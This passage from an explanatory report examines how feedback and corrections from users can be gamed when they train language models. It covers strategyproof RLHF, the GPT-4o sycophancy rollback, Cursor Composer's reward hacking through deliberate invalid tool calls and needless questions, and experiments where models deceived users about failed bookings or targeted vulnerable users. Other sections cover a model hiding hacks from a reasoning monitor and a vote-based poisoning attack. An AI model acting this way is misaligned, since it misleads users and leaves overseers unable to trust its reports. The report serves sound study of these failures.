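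- Promotion: the user sells a date library and says that the built-in one is unreliable.
- Sabotage: the user wants the assistant to get worse.

Exaggeration, promotion and sabotage are strategic corrections, in which users misstate what they believe or want in order to change the trained model. A user's minority view about their own invoices isn't false, and it misleads only if the developer applies it to everyone.

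Honest mistakes can outnumber valid corrections. Duolingo, a language-learning app, lets learners report a rejected translation they think is right. About 10% of the reports were correct, and most of the rest contained typos or other errors by well-meaning learners. In a later post, Duolingo said it received 200,000 reports a day, most of them about rejected answers. Staff accepted about 15% of the rejected-answer reports they reviewed. Reviewers get the most promising reports first, so they would probably accept a smaller share of all such reports.

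The best evidence about minority views comes from people comparing answers. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted a separate preference model to each of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses. They found that people often disagreed about which qualities were good, not only about how much each mattered. The researchers then simulated a single model for everybody, combining the preferences through RLHF and two other methods. Under each method, some people ended up worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random.

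Exaggeration is harder to document, because an exaggerated rating looks like a strong opinion. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a user who rates a response 0 or 10 to pull the average as far as possible towards their real score. They also say that weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast, but forecasters may instead do this because they expect more complaints about unexpected rain than unexpected sunshine.

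Some users file false reports for commercial promotion. Spammers, for example, reported huge numbers of their own messages to Gmail as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to let them through. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The article also describes sabotage. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app, and a post on a black-market forum discussed using Google to take out a competitor.

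Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a model, but it is unclear how much of its behavior was learned. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps in March 2016, and in less than a day it was posting praise of Hitler. According to CNN (2016), Tay picked up new language from conversations, but it also echoed whatever a user typed after "repeat after me", which requires no learning. Other users tricked it into agreeing with hateful remarks. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a specific vulnerability but, as The Next Web (2016) pointed out, didn't say what it was.

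Several of these motives can produce the same signal. Tessa Lyons, who ran Facebook's work against misinformation, said in an interview carried by the South China Morning Post that people often flagged a story as false because they disagreed with its premise or wanted to hurt a particular publisher.

### When misreporting pays

A user gains from misreporting when

$$G(w) > c + qF$$

Here $G(w)$ is the expected benefit of moving the model with a false report of weight $w$, compared with reporting honestly. The extra effort of misreporting is $c$, the chance of being caught is $q$, and the penalty if caught is $F$. Raising $w$ raises $G$ but does not by itself change the right-hand side. For one user among millions, $G$ is usually close to zero, so extra weight first affects people who care a great deal about a particular output, such as sellers, campaigners and spammers. Bursztein therefore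 warns against giving too much weight to the errors that users report.

The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again* describes residents who filed false reports to keep traffic off their streets. Waze is a navigation app that reroutes drivers using other drivers' reports. When roadworks and navigation apps sent several hundred extra cars an hour down Timothy Connor's street in Maryland, he began posting false reports of wrecks and speed traps every rush hour. He had a lot to gain, the reports were easy to make, and Waze was unlikely to do worse than suspend him, which it did after two weeks. In the Los Angeles region, several neighbours would file the same false report to make it more credible.

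Connor said his false reports to Waze "didn't do much". Waze could tell whether a phone was moving, and its spokeswoman said the next ten drivers would report that a fake accident wasn't there. A correction to a chatbot is rarely checked this way, because other users don't see the conversation.

### The mean, the median and a triple vote

How much a user can gain also depends on how the developer combines reports. Suppose five users want the length of a model's answers, on a numerical scale, to be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If they report truthfully and the developer averages their reports, the length is set to 4. The last user can move it to 6 by reporting 16, since $(2+3+4+5+16)/5=6$. If the last user's correction counts triple, a report of about 9.3 is enough, since $(14+3\times 9.33)/7\approx 6$. With the extra weight, the user needs a smaller lie, which is harder to spot.

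Exaggerating a report doesn't change the median, which is the middle report in order of size. It is still 4 whether the last user reports 6 or 16. But giving that user triple weight raises it to 5, because the reports are then 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 6.

| Rule | Result if the last user is honest | Last user's best report | Result after that report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 4 | 16 | 6 |
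| Mean, triple weight | 4.6 | 9.3 | 6 |
| Median, equal weights | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Median, triple weight | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Median, over half the weight | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A user with more than half the total weight decides the outcome alone and has no need to lie.

Averaging can also mislead developers about what users want if everyone exaggerates. On a scale from 0 to 10, the five users might all want something between 2 and 6 but report 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The mean is still 4, which looks fine, and none of them can get a better result by changing their own report. But a developer reading the reports would conclude that the users held extreme views.

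### What strategyproof training can guarantee

A rule for combining reports is strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting. The median is strategyproof in the example as long as each user likes a setting less the further it is from their own choice. Language models have many qualities to set at once, and developers have to infer what people want from noisy choices. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied that harder problem. (This is separate from the work on self-distillation, which has the same first author.)

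They assume $k$ labellers, each of whom compares $n$ fixed pairs of outputs. Labeller $i$ has a reward function, and $J_i(\pi)$ is the average reward that a model $\pi$ earns under it. Write $D_i^*$ for the labeller's honest answers, $\tilde D_i$ for answers that imitate some other reward function, $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's answers and $\hat\pi$ for the model that training produces. The training method is strategyproof if, for every labeller, every lie and every set of answers from the others,

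$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*,D_{-i}))\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i,D_{-i}))\big]$$

It is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if lying can gain at most $\varepsilon$.

Methods that maximise the labellers' total reward fail this test, as a small example from the paper shows. Suppose one labeller cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both qualities, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labellers report honestly, A wins with a total reward of 1 to B's 3/4. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's reported total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, so B wins. The first labeller's actual reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

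A single strategic labeller can do far more damage than that. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a worst case in which all labellers but one care about the same quality, and the dissenter cares about another. The model can give an answer that is excellent by the majority's standard, or one that has a little of what the dissenter wants and a lot of a third quality that nobody cares about. By claiming to care intensely about the third quality, the dissenter gets the second answer chosen, and nearly all the achievable reward is lost. The construction lets one labeller report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined, so exaggerating a preference works like giving oneself extra weight.

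Strategyproof methods have a serious drawback of their own, which is that they must either obey one labeller or never choose among more than two answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about elections. Under the theorem, if three or more candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by lying, then one fixed voter's favourite always wins. The proof turns an election into a training problem by treating each candidate as an answer and each voter as a labeller whose reward is 1 for their favourite, just under 1 for their second choice and close to 0 for the rest. If nobody could manipulate the training method, nobody could manipulate the corresponding election, so the theorem's limits apply to the method too.

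If the dictator's favourite is everybody else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everybody else's favourite, the method picks an answer with a total reward of about 1 when another would have earned almost $k$. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't solve the problem. If each labeller has a different favourite but they all share a second choice, the method still picks someone's favourite, worth about 1 in total, instead of the shared second choice, worth almost $k$. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total in the worst case, or 20% with five labellers. This bound is not an estimate of the usual loss.

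To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

1. It estimates from each labeller's comparisons how much they value each of $d$ known features of an answer.
2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate.
3. It takes the median across labellers for each feature separately, which gives a range of possible medians because of the margins.
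4. It chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain from lying is at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

and if everyone is honest, the average reward per labeller falls short of the best possible by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

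where $C$ stands for constants that don't depend on $k$ or $n$. The coverage term $\kappa_i$ is small if labeller $i$'s comparisons are informative about everything a trained model might do. For $\kappa^*$, they only need to be informative about what the best model would do. More comparisons per labeller improve both guarantees. More labellers shrink the first part of the shortfall, because the median gets closer to the mean, but increase the second.

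These guarantees hold only if rewards add up over known features and the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The second assumption rules out the elections used in the proof, but it is a strong assumption because an answer can't usually become much shorter and also more thorough. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) similarly treats strict strategyproofness as too restrictive and instead only limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

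Wojtowicz and colleagues instead ignore how strongly people feel. Each person votes only on which of two responses is better, so no one can exaggerate the strength of their preference. Under their assumptions, which include additive rewards, any rule that settles each case by such votes is strategyproof, provided that an extra vote for a response never counts against it. Ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons approaches such a rule if people always choose the response they prefer, however slightly, and the training questions match those in deployment. But in the standard model of honest labelling, people with slight preferences sometimes choose the other response, so someone who always chooses the one they prefer gains influence.

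A rule that ignores how strongly people feel can do badly when a few people care intensely and most lean slightly the other way. In that case, following the preference of one randomly drawn person can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total welfare. However, Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four real datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and language-model responses.

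Their guarantee for that rule also holds with unequal weights, but only if the weights don't depend on what people report. Extra weight for corrections breaks this condition because it depends on what the user wrote. In the five-user example, suppose the developer gives triple weight to anyone who phrases a preference as a correction. Under the median, the last user can then move the setting from 4 to 5 by writing "that was wrong, it should be 6", without exaggerating the number. If all five users learn to do this, the setting returns to 4, and the developer can no longer tell corrections from ordinary preferences.

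### Charging, paying and reweighting

Payments can make honest reporting worthwhile while restricting the training method less. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of a fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and its preferences. Without payments, a group that values every answer to some degree, but not equally, can always gain by understating how much it values its least favourite.

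The solution extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, which charges participants for the loss they cause others by taking part. In the five-user example, if each user's loss in dollars is the squared distance between the setting and the one they want, the mean without the last user is 3.5 and the other four lose \$5 in total. When the last user honestly reports 6, the mean is 4 and the others lose \$6, so the last user pays the \$1 difference and also bears a loss of \$4. Reporting 16 would move the mean to 6 and remove that \$4 loss, but the others would lose \$30 and the charge would rise to \$25. The last user would therefore lose \$25 in total by lying, compared with \$5 by reporting honestly.

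Sun and colleagues tested this with models based on Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humorous ones. A group that overstated its size or reported more extreme preferences than it had got a model it liked better, but its charge rose by more than the benefit, so honesty was best in every case they report. Calculating the charges exactly requires another training run for each group, with that group left out. That may be feasible for ten hospitals but not for a chatbot's users, who would also stop sending corrections if they had to pay for them.

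Developers could instead pay for good feedback. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies payments based on hidden test questions with known answers. These suit factual corrections best because preferences typically have no single true label (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025). Peer prediction covers some of those cases by scoring each report on how well it predicts what others report. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such payments as a way to get truthful subjective reports when nobody can immediately observe the truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI models. According to that paper, the biggest practical obstacle is the assumption that all participants start with the same beliefs, though a large and diverse pool can make up for differences in beliefs.

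The other option is to pay in influence. In Hao and Duan's scheme, labellers report how likely it is that one response is better than another. The developer combines the reports, releases the model and later learns which response customers preferred. Each labeller's weight then changes according to

$$w_i^{t+1}=w_i^t\,(1-\alpha\,e_i^t)$$

Here $e_i^t$ is the labeller's average squared error in round $t$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly errors reduce the weight. A labeller who believes the probability is $q$ and reports $r$ expects a squared error of $(r-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $r=q$. For example, a labeller who believes the probability is 70% expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. If $\alpha=0.1$ and the labeller faces this choice in each of 100 rounds, always reporting 70% leaves them with about 2.5 times as much weight, on average, as always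 reporting 100%.

The scheme assumes that labellers want to keep their influence for a long time. A seller who needs one favourable change before a product launch could build up weight through honest reports and then use it to back a false one. The scheme also judges people against what customers turn out to prefer, so an honest labeller with unusual tastes loses weight just as a liar does. Whether a rule is safe depends on what people are trying to achieve. Hao and Duan find that the median stops encouraging honesty in their setting, because they assume that labellers want their own report to be chosen.

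Facebook has used a similar system, which scored users between 0 and 1 on how reliably they flagged false posts, according to AFP's *Facebook flags users who try to 'game' fact-checking effort* (2018). Repeatedly flagging accurate posts moved a user's score towards zero. The score was one of many signals used to decide which posts fact-checkers should see first, and Facebook denied that it was an overall reputation score. The system needed no payments or theory of what users wanted, but it relied on professional fact-checkers to settle who was right.

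### How well the theory fits ordinary users

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes a panel of labellers who each judge many examples that someone else has chosen. Most users send few corrections or none, and they choose which answers to correct. The paper's guarantees become very weak under those conditions, because the shortfall contains the factor $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of labellers and $n$ is the number of comparisons from each. If there were ten times as many labellers, each would have to supply a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that factor constant. With a million users and a few corrections from each, the formula guarantees nothing.

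The theory also assumes that people have settled preferences to report or misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often make up an answer on the spot. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators from the data flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. This suggests that part of the problem is noise, and no incentive can make people report a preference they don't have.

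Most users probably never think about training, so they don't misreport to influence it. Strategyproofness gives people no reason to misstate their beliefs, but it doesn't fix beliefs that are wrong, and the Duolingo figures suggest that wrong beliefs could account for most factual corrections. A more practical approach for this group is to estimate the quality of each person's feedback. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and using their choices to filter and weight their feedback. This method is meant for unvetted users, whereas earlier work on incentives typically assumes contracted professionals. It may still misclassify people with unusual taste as careless.

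Spammers, sellers and organised campaigns fit the theory better in one respect, since they have stable goals and act on them repeatedly. But the guarantees assume that each labeller is a separate person, and someone with a thousand accounts has a thousand votes. A party that controls more than half the reports on a question can set even the median, and on an obscure question that may not take many accounts.

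The incentive to misreport largely disappears when a correction changes only the user's own version of the model, because there are no other users' preferences to outweigh. In this case $k=1$, so the $1/k$ bound allows the best possible result. A user who misreports their preferred date format, for example, gets a worse assistant. Intent corrections can often stay in a personal version, but factual corrections and general norms are usually meant for the shared model, where the incentive remains.

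## How extra weight changes what the model learns to do

Even if every user is honest, giving corrections extra weight can teach a model the wrong thing, because training then rewards it for avoiding corrections. The model can avoid them by doing good work, but also by flattering the user, leaving the risky part of a task undone, or hiding its mistakes.

A rough formula shows why these alternatives can pay. Write $C$ for the chance that an answer draws a correction:

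$$C=f\,n\,o+(1-f)\,m$$

Here $f$ is the chance that the answer is faulty, $n$ the chance that the user notices the fault, $o$ the chance that a user who notices it objects, and $m$ the chance that the user objects to a sound answer. Suppose that 20% of answers are faulty, that users notice half of the faults and object to half of those they notice, and that they object to 5% of sound answers. Then 9% of answers draw a correction. Halving the number of faulty answers lowers this to 7%, making faults half as likely to be noticed lowers it to 6.5%, and never saying anything that a user might wrongly dispute lowers it to 5%. With these invented numbers, training rewards the model less for reducing faulty answers than for either of the other two changes.

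A heavier penalty for corrections makes all of these changes more rewarding, including the bad ones. It also gives corrections more weight relative to any other signal of whether the answer was right. Which changes the model learns depends largely on what it happens to try during training, and most models can adopt a warmer tone much more easily than they can learn to understand someone's codebase better.

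The pressure to keep faults from being noticed comes from reactions that the pipeline counts as a negative reward, such as a thumbs-down or an annoyed reply. Using a user's correction as the training target doesn't reward the model for hiding faults, but it also doesn't fix faults that users never saw.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involves sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025).

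OpenAI says it trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

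Changes that pass separate tests could still fail in combination. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one. If two changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.12, either one alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04. Reinforcement learning then makes flattering answers more likely.

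It is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings were to blame. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no comparison of the update with and without the new reward, but it said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who asks whether their own business plan is any good has a stake in hearing yes, unlike a paid annotator reading the same exchange. That stake makes users' corrections seem more sincere than annotators' judgements, but it also makes users easier to win over.

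Huang's figures on pushback support the same conclusion. Users objected less often when the model wrongly endorsed what they said than when it correctly challenged them, so a model trained to avoid objections could do better by endorsing a mistaken user than by correcting one. The gap nearly closed when a second model relabelled some of the challenges, but a model would still have gained no advantage by correcting mistaken users.

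### Why the tests before release missed it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the automated and A/B test results over the testers' impressions.

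The A/B test used thumbs ratings as one of its measures, so it shared a weakness with the training reward. If users approve of flattery, training on their approval makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores higher on a test based on that approval. The testers were useful because they judged the model by a different standard.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, to add sycophancy tests, to give hands-on testing more influence, and to let volunteers try some updates early.

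### OpenAI's use of feedback since then

OpenAI kept using feedback from its users. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it had changed how it used feedback, without explaining how, and was working on measures of long-term usefulness.

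According to the same post, OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is worth coming back to. A single compliment is more likely to win a thumbs-up than a return visit. But return visits still don't distinguish users who were helped from those who enjoy the flattery or have come to depend on the chatbot. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Semafor, had already made a similar complaint about the April update, saying that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement".

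A more direct remedy is to measure sycophancy and penalise it. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used the score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on an offline test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The real-traffic result is more convincing, because a model trained against a sycophancy score should do well on prepared tests of sycophancy. Both results still depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy, so any flattery that the scoring misses would go unpenalised in training and undetected in testing.

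OpenAI also continued to train part of the product on user signals. GPT-5's router decides whether a fast model or a slower, more careful one handles a request, and OpenAI trained it continuously on signals that included users' preferences and their decisions to switch models.

OpenAI also uses complaints to test its models. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model's performance in cases flagged by users, in its chapter on hallucinations (confident false statements). *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two related models, has a section with the same title. A complaint used only for testing doesn't train the model to please the person who made it.

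### Broken tool calls and needless questions

At Cursor, training on user reactions taught the coding agent Composer to avoid work it might get wrong. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

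In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the first two measures are close to what the training rewards.

Meanwhile, Composer had learned two forms of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developer didn't intend. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. That kept the example from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

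Because the model's own output determined whether an example counted, a filter meant to keep rubbish out of the training data had become a way to escape a penalty. Other filters could fail in the same way if they depend on something the model controls, such as an answer's length or whether it contains code.

The second evasion was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. In a hypothetical example, an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user reverts it, while a question earns 0. An agent faces 100 tasks. Users would keep 90% of its edits on the 60 easy tasks and 40% on the 40 hard ones.

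| | Edits kept | Edits reverted | Total reward | Share of edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits on every task | 70 | 30 | 40 | 70% |
| Asks questions on the hard tasks | 54 | 6 | 48 | 90% |

The agent that avoids the hard tasks earns more reward and looks more reliable, although it has done less of the work. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated, but it kept favouring questions no matter how rarely Composer edited. Without a fix, the editing rate would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Asking questions to avoid work is difficult to penalise without making the agent overconfident, because users sometimes want the agent to ask.

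### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, but argue it is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so they see each attempted hack as a bug report.

Their own examples barely support this claim. They credit monitoring with catching the needless questions, and they don't mention a user complaint about either evasion. Users could easily miss both, because a broken tool call looks like an ordinary glitch and a clarifying question looks like diligence. A user would have to see many sessions to notice that the model tended to ask questions when the task was hard, and only Cursor could see that many.

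Cursor's team also says that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. This is true by definition, but both evasions arose because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. The argument works best for failures that interrupt users' work and that users can trace to the model. If an agent deleted the wrong files, for example, users would complain quickly. For subtler failures, the useful protection was a chart of how often Composer edited code, and it depended on someone at Cursor thinking to make it. The short release cycle helps with repairs, but it also lets an evasion grow through several releases in a day.

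### Manipulation aimed at the users it works on

OpenAI and Cursor discovered these problems after they had occurred. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) set out to see how far such training could go. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, talk to simulated users. They then selected the conversations users rated best and worst, used KTO to train the model toward the best and away from the worst, and repeated the process with the updated model until ratings stopped improving.

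The simulated users, who were also language models, appeared in four settings:

- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted to do something harmful and liked encouragement. The trained model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small hit before a food critic's visit was a great idea.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error message. The model learned to announce that the booking had succeeded, to talk people out of booking, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong.
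- In advice conversations, users were undecided about a risky action. If they took it, they enjoyed it at first and gave later messages better ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree with users' opinions however extreme they were, including support for political violence.

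Before training, the model behaved well except in some cases in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme, although nobody directly rewarded lying or encouraging drug use. The model occasionally gave slightly more agreeable answers by chance, those answers earned better ratings, and each round built on the last.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic: only 2% of users rewarded it, and the rest preferred honest advice. The model also saw a short memory of each user, with clues to their character. It learned to behave properly with most users and harmfully with the 2%.

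In one pair of test conversations that differed only in the memory, a man called Mateo described losing his temper at work and at home. When the memory described him as independent, the model praised his courage in facing the problem and suggested looking for its causes. When the memory described him as gullible, the model said that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

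This sort of behaviour is very hard to see in averages. If flattery raises approval from 40% to 90% among 2% of users, overall approval rises by one percentage point, which would look like a small success in an A/B test. Someone reading 100 randomly chosen conversations would see about two with the affected users. Confining each user's corrections to a personal version of the model removes most of the reason to misreport, but a version trained on the approval of someone who likes flattery will still learn to flatter them.

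The experiments show what behavior this kind of training can produce, but they give little evidence of how often it happens in real products. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and the simulated users rewarded what their instructions told them to reward. Clear clues in the memory also made the vulnerable users easy to identify. In follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the model could still learn to target them using arbitrary traits, subtle differences in their first message, or their second message alone, though in some tests it had slightly more trouble telling users apart.

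### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

The second approach was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and veto harmful ones before training. The versions tested included a general instruction to look for harm, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale on which anything rated above 2 was vetoed. Another version used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best, and their benefits didn't add up when versions were combined.

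In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, because that was now the best way to earn approval. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The booking tool failed. A model trained without the filter invented dates and a price for the pass. The model trained with it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. The user would eventually have discovered a false booking, but had no reason to complain about the friendly advice.

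In the therapy and political settings, the filter failed in a different way. It removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that remained.

Standard safety tests mostly did not detect the change. The table gives scores on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language for models trained in the therapy setting. Higher scores are worse.

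| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback on users' work | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users reward harm | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users reward harm | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Safety data mixed into training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. The one trained with added safety data scored best, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. A developer who relied on these scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs from the same kinds of conversation that the model trained on, which usually only the developer can do, because a general test may never contain the cue that triggers the behaviour.

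### Penalising the words instead of the act

A training run at Google produced a clearer example of concealment. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether the model is cheating. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

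Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

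These percentages are easier to interpret as counts, assuming that the signs in the solutions rise and fall with the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The model would mention 80 of them, down from 89, and leave 46 unmentioned, up from 11. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have seen a great improvement, even though the model cheated more.

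In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that applied the penalty, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though both runs were small. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Users' corrections have the same limitation as the penalty in this run, although that penalty didn't come from users. People can only object to what they see. Suppose a coding agent can't get a test to pass, so it writes the expected result directly into the program and admits this in its summary. The user objects, and the objection counts against the whole response. Training can make that response less likely by teaching the agent to solve the problem properly or by teaching it to leave out the admission. The second is usually easier. Extra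 weight on the correction would strengthen the lesson without clarifying which of the two the user meant. The booking assistant was in the same position, since it tended to receive negative feedback when it mentioned the error.

A developer can counter this by rewarding the admission, provided it can tell what happened. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for instance by disabling its tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. OpenAI knew the truth because it had disabled the tools itself. When browsing tools failed, GPT-5's reasoning model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for the earlier model o3. On coding tasks, the rate was 17%, compared with 47%. The two models differ in other ways, so this training may not account for the whole improvement. It also covers only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to stage.

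Asking users for feedback later could also help. A traveller who rates a booking assistant after reaching the hotel desk knows whether there is a room. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and users to judge the finished result instead of each edit, which they think will make feedback rarer but clearer. A finished result exposes some failures that a single reply can hide, but it also involves many more steps that the user will never look at.

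## How much false feedback it takes to change a model's beliefs and values

Honest users can teach a model to flatter them and hide its mistakes. False corrections could do more direct damage, by making the model repeat a falsehood to everyone who asks or behave badly towards people who gave no feedback. Most of the evidence on how many false corrections this would take comes from experiments on poisoning, which means putting chosen examples into training data to change the resulting model.

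### Teaching a falsehood by voting

In most poisoning experiments, the attacker writes the model's answers as well as the ratings, but a chatbot's customers can only send prompts and vote on the replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel and colleagues limited the attacker to those two actions, so the attacker has to get the model to produce the falsehood before approving it.

The attack relies on requests that the model sometimes answers falsely and sometimes truthfully. The attacker approves the false answers and disapproves of the true ones. Approval would have little effect on a false answer the model always gave, because that answer could hardly become more likely, and the attacker couldn't approve a false answer the model never gave. What the model learns also transfers better if the request resembles the question that other people will ask later.

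Hillel and colleagues tried this on two models of about 7 billion parameters and report their main results for one of them, Zephyr-7B-beta. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. Most runs used KTO, the training objective for single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After training, the researchers asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement. They also asked it open questions and had GPT-4o check the answers for the falsehood.

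| What the false votes taught | Objective | False option chosen | Falsehood in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal exists | KTO | 5% before, 51% or 65% after | No clear change |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 34% before, 81% after | No clear change |
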